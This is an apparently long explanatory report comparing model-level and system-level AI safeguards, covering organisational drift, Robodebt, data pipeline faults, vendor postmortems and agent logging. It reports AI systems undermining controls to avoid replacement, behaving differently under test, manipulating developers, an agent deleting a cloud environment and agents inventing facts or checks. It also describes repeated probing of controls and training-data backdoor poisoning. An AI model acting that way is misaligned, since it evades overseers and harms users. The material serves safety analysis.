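Reading variety as complexity or capability is also a stretch. *Requisite Variety, Autopoiesis, and Self-organization* traces the complexity reading to a 2004 work by Bar-Yam, and the *Singapore Consensus* leaves the choice of measures to future research. For example, a model that gets better at mathematics gains no new ways to act if it can still only propose a payment.

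Enough variety does not guarantee success. A clerk with all four corrections will still get claims wrong without seeing the scan. *Special Operations Forces* (2016) argues that a controller must also act on the right scale, and *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) also considers how often the controller can intervene.

A controller can also improve its chances by reducing the variety of situations it faces and increasing the variety it can handle. The management theorist Stafford Beer described organisations that do both for their managers, and *The CASE Framework* (2026) applies his work to AI agents in companies. Access limits reduce the variety that reaches human reviewers, while a monitor that reads thousands of actions for one reviewer increases what that reviewer can handle. Chin and colleagues go further and define control as the ability to set goals and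 reliably achieve them. By that definition, people can keep control of what they care about, such as a reliable food supply, without directly controlling the AI.

The argument also applies to training. A developer must use a limited number of tests and ratings to shape behaviour in a practically unlimited number of situations. If the model learns the right aim, it can work out for itself how to behave in situations they didn't cover, but the law gives no reason to expect that it will learn that aim.

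### A component that looks for gaps

*AI Safety Is a Category Error*, an essay that argues for system-level controls, compares a model to a hard disk. A disk is dangerous as the only storage for a hospital's records, but may be fine if it holds one of many copies spread across three distant data centres. The essay warns that one hurricane could destroy two copies if both are in Miami.

Hurricanes don't look for the data centre with the weakest roof, however, and an agent might do something like that. Say two controls each miss a tenth of harmful actions, and their misses are independent. A single harmful action gets past both 1 per cent of the time. If an agent can make 100 separate attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is

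$$1-0.99^{100} \approx 0.63$$

The first figure comes from treating the agent as a passive part. If the agent keeps trying, the second figure is the one that matters, and an agent that learns from each attempt would probably do even better.

Some people expect agents to have reasons to keep trying to get around controls. *How human like do safe AI motivations need to be* describes an argument, which it associates with Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, that training may leave a model with a tangle of strange drives that happened to earn high ratings. Those drives could lead to catastrophe in a more powerful model or in unfamiliar situations. The essay takes the argument seriously but finds it less worrying than they do, especially for models of intermediate capability. The 2025 *Singapore Consensus* reported that existing systems had already undermined controls in some scenarios, for example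 to avoid being replaced, but judged their abilities too limited for a real loss of control.

The best reply is that engineers can design controls to withstand an opponent. Banks, for example, limit what each clerk can do alone because they do not assume that their clerks are honest. The 63 per cent figure also applies only if nobody reacts to the failed attempts. If the operator shut the agent down after the first blocked action, the agent would get only one try and the figure would fall back to 1 per cent. Researchers working on "AI control", which the *Singapore Consensus* lists among its priorities, assume that the model may be working against its overseers. This answers the claim that system-level controls must treat the model as passive, but it doesn't show that the controls work.

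### The objection to product-safety rules

Rick Korzekwa of the research group AI Impacts makes a related complaint about regulation in *Product safety is a poor model for AI governance* (2023). He describes a common type of proposal in which a company builds an AI, evaluates it, and then either releases it or sends it back for more work. This approach suits car brakes, which threaten the public only once the car is on the road, but he gives two reasons why it fails for advanced AI.

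An AI can behave differently in tests than in use. The researcher Charles Ofria found a similar gap in an experiment with simulated organisms, which he wanted to stop from evolving to reproduce faster. He measured each mutant in a separate test environment and removed any that reproduced faster than its parent. Reproduction rates eventually rose anyway, because the organisms had evolved to recognise the inputs of the test environment and stop reproducing there.

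His other reason is that an advanced AI could do harm before release, for instance by manipulating its developers or exploiting a weakness in their hardware, and a rule that applies only at release would not prevent that harm.

Both points are sound, but they don't favour the model over the system. The organisms fooled a test, so the example counts at least as much against model-level checks as against anything outside the model. Harm during development is a reason for developers to limit access and monitor activity in their own offices, which means using system-level controls earlier. Korzekwa doesn't claim that training solves the problem. He regards verification as unsolved and thinks product-safety rules may still help in combination with others, especially early on. He objects to a single inspection at the end, whereas Leveson and Thomas want the analysis to begin before anyone builds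 anything.

### What is left to disagree about

In practice the two camps have moved closer together. *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025) describes alignment as "robust reasonable compliance", a property of the model, yet it also ranks detection above prevention. Anthropic, whose research with AE Studio concerns what models learn, also depends on filters outside the model. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reported in 2026 that an upgraded system for blocking harmful requests was more reliable and much cheaper to run. According to Dung and Mai, researchers increasingly combine several safeguards because they trust none of them alone. Narayanan and Kapoor, on the other side, want models to refuse some requests outright.

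The remaining questions are mostly factual. Better training will prevent few failures in real use if most come from information the model never received, but if most come from how the model handles good information, the developer is better placed to act than thousands of deployers. It also matters whether outside controls can contain more capable agents without making them useless, and whether a model that misbehaves despite its training also tends to evade the monitor.

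## The case that organisations, not components, are the weak point

People who want safer models and people who want better controls around them disagree about where to put safeguards, but both mostly assume that somebody will pay for the safeguards, staff them and act on what they reveal. Other researchers think safety usually breaks down because organisations fail to do these things. The benefits office could install a good data check and then tell staff to skip it because claims are piling up. Leveson and Thomas partly address this problem by including managers in their control structures, but their method ends with a list of requirements that somebody still has to decide to meet.

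### Where engineers draw the boundary

*Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (Selbst, boyd and colleagues, 2019) describes five "traps" of abstraction, which are mistakes that researchers make when they try to build fair machine-learning systems. Abstraction means leaving out details to make a problem workable. Programmers need it, but it goes wrong when the missing details decide the outcome.

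In the framing trap, engineers define the system too narrowly to include the people and institutions who determine the result. The main example is software that American courts use to estimate the risk that a defendant will miss a hearing. If engineers define the system as the algorithm alone, they can check whether its scores are accurate. If they include the data, they can also check whether the scores treat racial groups differently. But both definitions leave out the judge, who decides whether to release the defendant, set bail or order detention. Judges may follow the scores, ignore them, or depart from them more often for some defendants than for others.

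Suppose the software recommends detention for 20 per cent of defendants in each of two groups, so its developer advertises equal treatment. Judges follow every recommendation for the first group. In the second group they also detain a quarter of the people the software would release. The share of the second group in detention is then

$$0.20 + 0.25 \times 0.80 = 0.40$$

or twice the share of the first. The recommendations are still equal, and no test of the software would reveal the difference.

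Selbst and colleagues suggest that engineers draw the boundary around at least one technical and one social element, here the score and the judge's decision, and state which parts a fairness guarantee covers. They do not ask engineers to model the whole of society, which they consider impossible.

The other four traps also come from ignoring the setting. Designers move a tool to a place where its assumptions no longer hold (portability), or replace a disputed idea such as fairness with a formula (formalism). They overlook how people change their behaviour once they start using the tool (ripple effect), or never consider that the best answer might involve no new technology (solutionism). Selbst and colleagues recommend checking for the traps roughly in reverse order, so that designers first ask whether to build anything.

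Their subject is fairness, but extending the argument to safety seems a small step, since whether a claimant loses their home also depends on what people do with the model's output. People other than engineers also leave things out. Dignum and Dobbe (2025), in *Misabstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, point out that abstraction is a general principle of systems made up of people and technology. For example, a manager who looks only at the number of claims completed each day leaves out whether the decisions were right.

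### How organisations drift

In *Risk management in a dynamic society*, Jens Rasmussen (1997) offers an explanation of how competent people end up running an unsafe operation. He pictures their work as moving within a space that has three boundaries: financial failure, unacceptable workload and the limit of safe operation. Managers push for lower costs and staff look for easier ways to do the job, and both pressures move the work towards the limit of safe operation.

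Having several safeguards can hide this movement, because when one lapses, the others usually prevent visible harm. Whether one person's shortcut is safe then depends on which shortcuts people in other departments take. Rasmussen concludes that layered defences tend to decay when pressure to cut costs dominates.

One of Rasmussen's cases is the ferry that capsized outside the Belgian port of Zeebrugge in 1987 after sailing with its bow doors open. He traces the causes through ship design, cargo, passenger numbers, port facilities, scheduling and the crew's working patterns. People in different parts of the operation were trying to be efficient at their own jobs, and none of them could easily see how their decisions combined. Rasmussen thinks that if someone had prevented the immediate cause of such an accident, another cause would very likely have set it off later, which is plausible but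 hard to test.

The benefits office could drift in the same way. Say a caseworker handles 60 claims in a working day of 450 minutes, which allows seven and a half minutes for each, and comparing the scan with the record takes five. Managers raise the caseload by 5 per cent every quarter. The first rise costs about 21 seconds per claim, which hardly seems worth an argument. After the ninth, the caseworker has

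$$\frac{450}{60 \times 1.05^{9}} \approx 4.8$$

minutes per claim and can no longer check every scan. Most scans match the record, so nothing seems to change.

Pressure can also come from a usage target. *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why* (Huang, 2026) reports that Amazon told its engineers to use its AI coding tool for at least 80 per cent of their weekly work. Weeks later, the tool deleted and recreated a cloud environment, which caused a 13-hour outage. The timing doesn't prove that the target was to blame, but an investigation of the tool alone would not have considered the target.

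Rasmussen doubts that wider safety margins help much, because people adapt and use them up. Safety campaigns work only while they continue. He prefers to show people where the limit of safe operation is and let them practise working near it.

### The person nearest the accident

After an accident, blame often falls on the last person who could have prevented it. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for an automated system over which they had limited control. A car's crumple zone protects the driver in a crash, but a moral crumple zone protects the technology's reputation while its operator takes the blame.

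In March 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. A safety driver sat at the wheel to monitor the car and take over in an emergency. US accident investigators found that the software had failed to recognise the pedestrian correctly. The car was a Volvo with its own automatic braking, which was switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. Elish cites an assessment that the Volvo's system would otherwise have stopped the car in time. But within days, the local police chief said that Uber was probably not at fault and that charges against the driver were possible.

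The driver was partly to blame. Video showed her looking down before the crash, and police said she had been streaming a television programme. But Elish objects to the job itself. Decades of research show that people are bad at watching a machine that rarely needs them and then taking over at a moment's notice, yet Uber relied on a person to do that.

Blame doesn't always fall this way. In the 1980s the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave patients massive overdoses, and investigators blamed the manufacturer's software. Elish notes that those accidents became public only after months of inquiry, whereas moral crumple zones tend to form just after a widely reported accident. She studied a few well-known cases, so she can't say how common the pattern is, and she doesn't claim to explain why gaps in responsibility arise.

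In the benefits office, the obvious person to blame would be the caseworker who approved £200 for the claimant with the missing zero. Managers could discipline the caseworker without changing the caseload or the approval screen. Experiments can measure how often reviewers catch errors, but employing a reviewer may protect the office from criticism even when the reviews achieve little.

### Robodebt

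Australia's Robodebt scheme is a larger and better documented failure. The Department of Human Services used it to recover supposed welfare overpayments, some dating back to the 2010–11 financial year. According to Information Age's *Crude and cruel shameful robodebt findings laid bare*, the department compared the income that recipients had to report every fortnight with income data from the tax office. To work out who owed money, it spread a person's annual income evenly over the year.

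Before Robodebt, a compliance officer would normally look into a mismatch and could ask the employer for records. The scheme largely removed that step. Recipients had to prove the department wrong, sometimes with payslips several years old, and if they couldn't, the department relied on their averaged income.

Averaging works for someone who earns the same amount all year. The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*, by the author of an expert report for the later inquiry, explains that it fails for many people without standard full-time hours, and for students, because the academic year and the tax year don't coincide. Take an invented student who receives a benefit from July to December and earns nothing, then leaves university and earns 1,000 dollars a fortnight from January to June. The total is 13,000 dollars, or 500 for each of the year's 26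 fortnights. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above 100 a fortnight, the software calculates a debt of

$$13 \times 0.5 \times (500-100) = 2600$$

dollars for the 13 fortnights on benefit. The student owes nothing.

Robodebt used no machine learning. It followed a fixed rule, and the software did the division correctly. A better component would not have fixed it, because even an excellent model could not work out 26 fortnightly incomes from one annual total without more evidence. Robodebt doesn't show how often organisations misuse machine learning, or what new faults a trained model would add. But its rule was simple enough for anyone to check on paper, so the complexity of the technology does not excuse what followed.

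According to LSJ, the journal of the Law Society of New South Wales, the Department of Social Services raised concerns throughout January and February 2015, before the scheme began, that the plan needed a change in the law. On 20 February the responsible minister, Scott Morrison, signed a document that mentioned that this might be necessary. The two departments then prepared a proposal for Cabinet that did not disclose the use of averaging.

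Wilkie, a member of parliament, says in *Royal Commission blows lid on Robodebt* (2023) that he raised the alarm from 2016 in public, with ministers and with the Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government. The scheme also survived several official inquiries and numerous tribunal decisions against averaging, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*. *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by Australia's financial regulator, APRA, says the government did not announce until November 2019 that it would stop raising debts solely on the basis of averaging. So the remedy was a simple system-level control, a rule that required other evidence, and officials could have adopted it at the start.

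By then, the government had raised 1.73 billion Australian dollars in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, or about 4,000 dollars each, according to Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds robodebt scheme cruel and crude*. A Royal Commission, Australia's most powerful form of public inquiry, heard 115 witnesses, including mothers whose children had died by suicide after receiving debt notices. The *Report* of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) made 57 recommendations, and a sealed chapter recommended referring individuals for civil and criminal prosecution. The Commission called the scheme a "crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal" and found the Cabinet proposal misleading.

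Rasmussen's theory explains only part of this. Pressure to save money may explain why averaging appealed to officials, but drift happens when people can't see that they are nearing a limit, and some of these officials had been told about it. Making a limit more visible does little to stop people who are concealing it, and The Daily Aus' *Crude and cruel* (2023) reports that the commissioner, Catherine Holmes, accused officials of "dishonesty and collusion" to hide the scheme's illegality.

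### Is this only hindsight?

An engineer could object that this view can explain any accident afterwards but can't predict one. Almost every organisation is short of money and time, so after a disaster an investigator can always find a manager who cut something, yet most organisations under the same pressure have no disaster. Even Robodebt, where people wrote their warnings down in advance, doesn't fully answer the objection, because somebody would still have to count how many other schemes attracted similar warnings and turned out fine.

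The view is more useful when stated as requirements an engineer can check before launch. The table compares four of them with the Royal Commission's recommendations.

| Demand | Question for the benefits office before launch | Related recommendations after Robodebt |
|---|---|---|
| Named owner | Who signs to confirm that the income rule is lawful and accurate? | Attach legal advice to proposals for ministers; document important decisions |
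| Authority to stop | Who can halt payments today, and would doing so hurt their own budget? | Pause recovery of a debt while the person disputes it |
| Protected reporting | Can a caseworker report a fault without going through the manager who caused it? | Consult front-line staff; have managers review and respond to their feedback |
| Route of appeal | Can claimants see the income figure and challenge it, and who hears the result? | Provide a clear path to review; tell senior officials about significant tribunal decisions |

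An appeal helps only the person who makes it unless someone uses the result to correct the rule. Many Robodebt recipients appealed and won, but the department kept averaging other people's incomes. The authority to stop a system is the weakest row in the table. None of the Robodebt Royal Commission's 57 recommendations gives a named official the power to suspend a whole automated scheme. Carlucci and colleagues similarly found no named person who could pause an AI model already in use.

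The office can also agree on a stopping rule in advance, which would make Rasmussen's limit visible. Suppose staff check a random sample of 50 claims each week, and payments stop if two or more contain the wrong income. When a tenth of all claims are wrong, the chance of a stop is

$$1 - 0.9^{50} - 50 \times 0.1 \times 0.9^{49} \approx 0.97$$

Even when only one claim in a hundred is wrong, the chance of a halt is about 9 per cent, so a well-run office would halt payments every few months. Managers would then be tempted to drop the rule. The office should decide beforehand who can change the rule, and run a drill to find out how long it takes to halt payments.

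All this takes time, which the organisation is often trying to save. Rismani and colleagues interviewed 30 practitioners at six companies about using hazard analysis on machine learning. Their answers suggested that it would give their work a useful structure but would be hard to adopt because the industry moves so fast. These four demands also might not stop senior officials from misleading their own ministers. A named owner can sign a false statement, and a manager can suppress a report, unless someone outside the organisation has the power to check.

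## Do failures start in the data pipeline, where model tests cannot see them?

Better training can do little about a wrong figure that looks correct when it reaches the model. At the benefits office, such a figure could affect thousands of payments without changing the model's test score.

Suppose the office recalculates every existing claim once a month, using earnings from a payroll company instead of asking for a new form. The company sends a file with one income field per person, which has always held monthly pay. Software multiplies it by 12 and divides by 52 to get weekly pay, and the model applies the usual rule of £200 a week minus half of any weekly earnings above £100. Someone paid £1,300 a month earns £300 a week, so they receive £100 a week.

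One month the payroll company switches the field to annual pay and nobody tells the office. The same claimant now has £15,600 in the field, which the software still treats as monthly pay:

$$15{,}600 \times \frac{12}{52} = 3{,}600$$

A person who earns £3,600 a week is entitled to nothing, so the model correctly proposes no payment for the record it received. The error multiplies everybody's earnings by 12, and payments stop at £500 a week, so anyone who really earns between about £42 and £500 a week wrongly gets nothing. Claimants with no earnings still get the right amount.

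The office tests its model on 500 stored claims with known answers. The model gets 490 right both before and after the change, because the stored claims still contain the old figures.

In 2015, Sculley, Holt and colleagues at Google described this kind of fault in *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*. They warned that when one team's model depends on another team's data, the data can change at any time, and even an improvement can do damage. If an input has always been slightly off, the model has probably learned to compensate, so correcting the input without notice makes the model's outputs worse. They also criticised passing around raw numbers with no indication of what the numbers mean, which is the weakness of the income field.

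Sculley and colleagues estimated that machine-learning code might make up at most 5 per cent of a mature system, with most of the rest moving data in and out. They were writing from experience and did not count failures. The code that moves data could make up most of a system without causing a large share of its failures.

Several checks could catch the switch to annual pay, but most of them only under certain conditions:

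| Check | When it runs | What happens to the annual figures |
|---|---|---|
| Schema rule | When the file arrives | They pass, unless the file also states the unit |
| Range rule | When the file arrives | The rule stops £15,600 but lets smaller sums through |
| Comparison with earlier data | Before the model reads the records | An alarm goes off if the change affects enough claimants |
| Provenance record | When software converts the pay | The conversion stops if the supplier gave the new format a new version number |
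| Digital signature | When the file arrives | They pass, because the payroll company did send them |
| Staged release | Before the office pays everyone | The first batch has far too many zero payments |

### Rules for format and range

A schema lists the name of each field in a dataset, the type of value it holds, and whether it may be blank. Software compares every incoming file with the schema. If the payroll company had renamed the field or sent words in place of numbers, this check would have rejected the file. But it would have accepted 15,600 in place of 1,300, because both are numbers. Adding "pounds per month" to the schema helps only if the supplier's file states a unit too.

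A range rule sets limits on the values. If the office accepts monthly pay between £0 and £10,000, the rule stops the claimant with £15,600. It doesn't stop a claimant who earns £80 a week, or £4,160 a year. The software treats the £4,160 as monthly pay and converts it to £960 a week, so someone who should receive the full £200 gets nothing. Reducing the £10,000 limit would catch more of these cases, but it would also hold up people who had received a bonus or back pay.

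The office also has to decide what to do with a claim that fails a check. If it pays nothing until a clerk has looked at the claim, the claimant is no better off than if the error had gone through. Paying last month's amount in the meantime is usually safer.

Zinkevich, Polyzotis and colleagues argued in *Data Validation for Machine Learning* (2019) that researchers had put far more effort into improving algorithms than into monitoring the data that go into them. They pointed out that errors in the input can cancel any gain in speed or accuracy, and they wanted engineers to treat the data as equally important.

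### Comparing new data with old

Software can also look at the whole file and ask whether it resembles earlier ones. Engineers call a change in the overall pattern "drift". One common measure, the population stability index (PSI), sorts the values into bands and compares the share in each band:

$$\text{PSI} = \sum_i (q_i - p_i)\,\ln\frac{q_i}{p_i}$$

Here $p_i$ is the share of the earlier data in band $i$ and $q_i$ is the share of the new data. A band adds nothing if its share has stayed the same and a positive amount if its share has gone up or down. For the income field, the shares might look like this:

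| Value in the income field | Last month | This month |
|---|---|---|
| £0 | 40% | 40% |
| £1 to £1,999 | 54% | 4% |
| £2,000 or more | 6% | 56% |

The first band adds nothing, so

$$\text{PSI} = (0.04-0.54)\ln\frac{0.04}{0.54} + (0.56-0.06)\ln\frac{0.56}{0.06} \approx 2.4$$

By a common rule of thumb, a value above 0.25 is a large change, so this file would trigger an alert before the model processed any of it.

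The payroll company might instead make the change for only one employer, whose staff are 2 per cent of claimants. If they all move from the middle band to the top one, the shares become 40, 52 and 8 per cent, and the PSI is about 0.007. No sensible threshold would catch a shift that small, but in an office with 10,000 claims, 200 people would lose money.

Calculating the PSI separately for each employer would reveal the change. It would also produce many more false alarms, because a small employer's figures vary a lot from month to month. Christmas overtime or a rise in the minimum wage can shift the whole file even when the data contain no errors.

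Comparing new data with old data can't reveal a fault that was there from the start. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, the averaged incomes could have looked much the same every year and still have been the wrong basis for a debt.

### Knowing where a figure came from

Provenance is the record of where data or a software component came from and what was done to it. For the claimant's £3,600, it might list the payroll company, the date of the file, version 4 of the file format, and the multiplication and division that produced a weekly figure. If the office wrote its conversion software for version 3, the software can detect the mismatch and stop. This works only if the supplier updates the version number when it changes the format, and a supplier that forgets to announce a change may well forget to update the number.

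The record is still useful after a mistake. When the first claimant complains, the office can use it to find and correct every payment that relied on the same file. Without the record, the office would probably correct only the payments of people who complained.

Versioning means keeping each state of a dataset, a model or a set of instructions under its own label. Sculley and colleagues describe a common precaution in which engineers keep using a frozen copy of an input until someone has checked the new one. However, frozen copies go out of date, and maintaining several at once costs money. The office needs this month's pay, so it can't freeze earnings, but it can freeze the definition of each field, the conversion software, the model and the model's instructions.

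A digital signature protects these frozen copies. The sender uses a secret key to produce a code from the file's contents, and the recipient checks the code with a matching public key. If the check succeeds, the file came from someone who holds the secret key and nobody has altered it since. The check would reveal whether someone had edited the income file on its way to the office or swapped the model for another. It doesn't test whether the contents are right, so the annual figures would still pass.

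### Trying a change on a few claims first

In a staged release, engineers apply a change to a small share of cases, check the results, and extend the change if they find no problems. If they find a problem, they return to the previous version, which is called rollback.

If the office recalculated 100 claims from the new file before paying anyone, it would find that nearly all of the 60 or so claimants with earnings had dropped to zero. But the office doesn't know that anything has changed, so it would have to run this check on every monthly file, comparing a first batch of recalculated claims with last month's payments.

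It could also ask the payroll company to include an invented employee who earns £1,300 a month, and check that the system would pay that person £100. This tests the whole pipeline instead of the model alone. Sculley and colleagues warn that such tests often require a lot of resources. This one would need few, but it would miss a change that affected only another employer.

Rollback restores the old software or file, but it can't undo an eviction, so detecting a failure quickly matters more than rolling back quickly.

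### Poisoned training data

Much of the text that developers use to train language models comes from the public web, where almost anyone can publish. An attacker can poison this data by planting documents that teach the model a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. Ordinary tests are unlikely to contain the trigger, so the model may look normal in all of them.

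*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested researchers' earlier assumption that an attacker needs to control a fixed percentage of the training data. If that were true, larger models would be harder to attack, because they train on more text and the attacker would have to plant more of it. The team trained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion weights. It included researchers from the Alan Turing Institute, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI.

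They found that 250 planted documents were enough at every model size, while 100 were not. The largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this made little difference. In the 13-billion-weight model, the planted documents made up 0.00016 per cent of the training text.

The backdoor in the main experiment only made the models produce gibberish. Anthropic says the result applies to simple backdoors with low-stakes behaviour, and models with 13 billion weights are probably much smaller than today's leading ones. In a separate experiment, further training on clean text gradually weakened a different backdoor. The study still undermines the idea that size alone protects a model, but it doesn't show that 250 documents could make a leading model do something dangerous.

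The data checks from the benefits office would be of little use here. If the planted documents were about as long as the others, there would be roughly 1.6 of them in every million. A developer who read 10,000 documents chosen at random would find at least one with a probability of

$$1-(1-0.0000016)^{10{,}000} \approx 0.016$$

or 1.6 per cent. A measure such as the PSI would hardly move. Provenance could help a developer that trained only on sources it trusted, but that would exclude most of the web.

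Poisoning puts the fault inside the model, so a test could reveal it if the tester happened to try the trigger. But no test of the model alone could have helped with the income field.

Hazard analysis could cover training data too, but it rarely does. In *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems*, Qi, Dong and colleagues (2023) surveyed 31 papers that applied STPA, or the accident model behind it, to systems that learn from data. Only two of the papers examined the system's development, and the rest examined only its operation. Qi and colleagues were proposing their own extension of STPA, which gave them a reason to look for this gap, but their table of the papers supports their finding.

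### Faults between the model and its users

A model can also give worse answers because of the machines and software that run it. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three such faults that affected the company's Claude models in August and September 2025.

The first began on 5 August, when 0.8 per cent of requests to the Sonnet 4 model started going to servers set up for much longer inputs. On 29 August a routine change in how Anthropic spread requests across its servers increased that share, which reached 16 per cent in the worst hour on 31 August. Once a request had gone to the wrong server, follow-up messages were likely to go there too. About 30 per cent of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, in this period had at least one message misrouted.

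The second fault was a wrong setting that sometimes put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions. The third came from a repair. Anthropic's engineers had been working around an error in how the software picked the next word fragment. In August they rewrote that code and removed the workaround because they believed they had fixed the cause. The workaround had been hiding a deeper error in a compiler, the software that translates code for the chips. With the workaround gone, the system could drop the most likely fragment.

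Users started to complain in early August, and Anthropic opened its investigation late in the month. Its own evaluations had missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Anthropic already released changes to a small group first, but this had not prevented the problem either. Privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read, and the three faults produced different symptoms on different machines, so the complaints seemed to have no common cause.

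A rough calculation shows how an average can hide the first fault. Suppose a misrouted request gets a correct answer 70 per cent of the time instead of 90 per cent. With 0.8 per cent of requests misrouted, the average score falls by

$$0.008 \times 20 = 0.16$$

percentage points. On a test of 1,000 questions, chance alone typically moves a score of 90 per cent by about one point in either direction. Nobody would notice the drop, even if the test questions took exactly the same route as users' requests. At 16 per cent the fall would be 3.2 points, which a careful tester might spot.

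Anthropic reversed the faulty changes and corrected the routing. It added a test for unexpected characters and developed evaluations that better distinguish a working system from a broken one. It also said it would run quality evaluations continuously on the live system, where the routing fault occurred.

Seven months later, the company had to explain another decline. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, from April 2026, traces it to three changes in the software around the model:

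- On 4 March, Anthropic reduced the default amount of reasoning, to make answers faster. It reversed this on 7 April.
- On 26 March, it released a change meant to delete old reasoning once from sessions that had been idle for an hour. A bug deleted it again at every later turn, so Claude seemed forgetful. Anthropic fixed this on 10 April.
- On 16 April, it added an instruction to keep answers short. Together with other changes to the instructions, this made the code worse, and Anthropic removed it on 20 April.

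The deletion bug got through human and automated code reviews, several kinds of test and use by Anthropic's own staff. The instruction to be brief had also passed weeks of internal testing. Engineers later ran a broader set of evaluations with and without individual lines of the instructions, and one showed a drop of 3 per cent. So a test can detect some faults outside the model if the tester includes the real instructions and asks enough questions. Anthropic now plans to run a broad set of evaluations on every change to Claude Code's instructions, and to release more gradually any changes that might make the model less capable.

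The decision to reduce reasoning was a different kind of mistake, one that no data check would have prevented. Anthropic's tests had shown slightly worse results, and the company judged that users would prefer the speed.

Both accounts come from the company responsible, which knows best what happened but also has a reputation to protect. They concern the quality of answers, and neither reports an injury or a financial loss. Still, they show that a developer with plenty of tests can run a degraded system for weeks, and that user complaints can be the first sign of it.

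### The change to Grok's instructions

In the xAI case, the fault was a deliberate edit. Elon Musk's company xAI runs Grok, a chatbot that replies to posts on the social network X. Like most chatbots, Grok is given a system prompt, a set of instructions the company places before the user's message.

In May 2025, Grok began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa. The next day, xAI said that somebody had made an "unauthorized modification" to the prompt at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, according to Neowin's *Criticism leads xAI to open source Grok system prompts*. IT-Online quotes more of the statement, which said that the edit told Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, that this broke xAI's policies, and that whoever made the edit had bypassed the company's review process for prompts. xAI did not name the person.

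Tests of the model before its release could not have caught this, because the edit came later and did not change the model's weights. One of xAI's existing controls failed. The company restored the old prompt and said it would publish Grok's prompts, add checks to stop employees from changing them without review, and set up a 24-hour team to respond to bad answers.

The second measure deals most directly with the cause. The service could enforce it by loading only prompts that carry a reviewer's digital signature, but this works only if the person who edits a prompt cannot also sign it. Publication lets outsiders look for suspicious changes, but they can't easily tell whether the published prompt is the one in use. The Decoder reports that xAI had given a similar explanation for an incident in February, so this was apparently the second time in three months that one person's edit had reached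 the public.

### How many failures start outside the model?

These cases show that model tests can miss faults in data, software and instructions. They don't show how common such faults are, because companies are more likely to publish accounts of strange failures than of ordinary wrong answers.

Interviews suggest that data problems are widespread. For *"Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work"* (2021), Nithya Sambasivan and colleagues at Google interviewed 53 people who build AI systems in India, the United States, and East and West Africa. Ninety-two per cent had experienced at least one "data cascade", in which an early problem with the data compounds and does harm later on. That is a share of people, not failures, and someone who has seen one data cascade may have seen a hundred failures with other causes.

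In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) counted failures by cause, tracing 95 failed runs by groups of AI agents back to the first error that led to the failure. They believe nobody had traced failures this way before at any scale.

| How the first error arose | Runs |
|---|---|
| The agent had adequate information and made a wrong decision | 40 |
| The agent made something up, such as a fact or a check it never did | 25 |
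| The agent misread or ignored something in its input | 10 |
| Agents passed work to one another incorrectly | 8 |
| A tool or connection caused the error | 7 |
| The original task description was defective | 4 |
| Something in the outside environment caused the error | 1 |

The first three rows account for 75 of the 95 runs, or 79 per cent, and in all of these runs the model handled its information badly. Some of the faulty handovers also began with a model, because one agent garbled the task before passing it to the others. In 68 runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed, but agents acted on that evidence in only seven. This supports the view that developers should improve the model first.

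It's weaker evidence about a benefits office, because faults in the data pipeline had little chance to occur. The agents were mostly answering test questions, and people who write test questions normally make sure they contain the right information. No payroll company could change a field, no human took part in the work, and in nearly all the runs the agents changed nothing in a system that other people used.

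Wang and colleagues used a language model, Claude, to do the classifying, and no human checked its labels. They did compare some of them with existing human labels, which marked the decisive mistake in 88 of the runs. The two sets of labels were within one step of each other 59 per cent of the time. Wang and colleagues also say that the type of error was the hardest to classify, so the numbers in the table could change.

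The same study gives good reason to distrust counts of causes in general. It includes a set of 58 failed runs, and in 26 of them the model supplier's content filter crashed the coordinating agent. In 25 of those 26, the surrounding software then printed a "final answer" that no agent had written. Wang and colleagues found this with a simple text search, so the finding doesn't depend on Claude's judgement. The people who originally labelled the runs blamed an agent other than the coordinator in 21 of the 25. An agent may well have made a real mistake earlier in those runs, but the labels had no category for a fault in the surrounding software, so anyone who relied on them would have missed the crashes.

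Wang and colleagues also asked which controls might have caught each error. Provenance was the most direct control in 20 runs, more than any other, mainly because a rule against storing claims without a source would have rejected many of the invented facts. Returning the agent to its state just before the error would have been enough in 35 runs. In 56 runs, the agent would have repeated the error after being returned, because the fault was in the plan, the task description or a rule about when to stop. These are judgements, and nobody has rerun the tasks with the controls in place.

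## Do logs and automated monitors catch failures in time?

In most of the failed runs that Wang and colleagues traced, the agents ignored evidence already in the record. To prevent such failures, a log has to contain the facts that would expose an error, and a monitor has to report them to someone who can still change the outcome.

### What a log should record

Suppose the benefits office now lets an agent look up records and call the payment tool. An investigator could learn almost nothing from a log entry that read "payment sent, £200". A more useful entry would have these parts:

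| Field | Entry for one payment | What an investigator can find out |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Agent 7, owned by the housing team | Which agent acted and who answers for it |
| Authority | May pay existing claims up to £250 a week | Whether the payment was within the limits at that moment |
| Inputs and their source | Earnings of £30, from the scan of form 4471 | Where a wrong figure came from |
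| Versions | Model 3.2, instructions of 1 April | Whether the agent used last year's rates |
| Tool call | Pay £200 to the account ending 806 | The exact amount and recipient |
| Result | Bank confirmed at 14:07, after a second attempt | Whether the office may have paid twice |
| Approval | Caseworker 12, for this amount and account, at 13:58 | Whether a person agreed to this payment |

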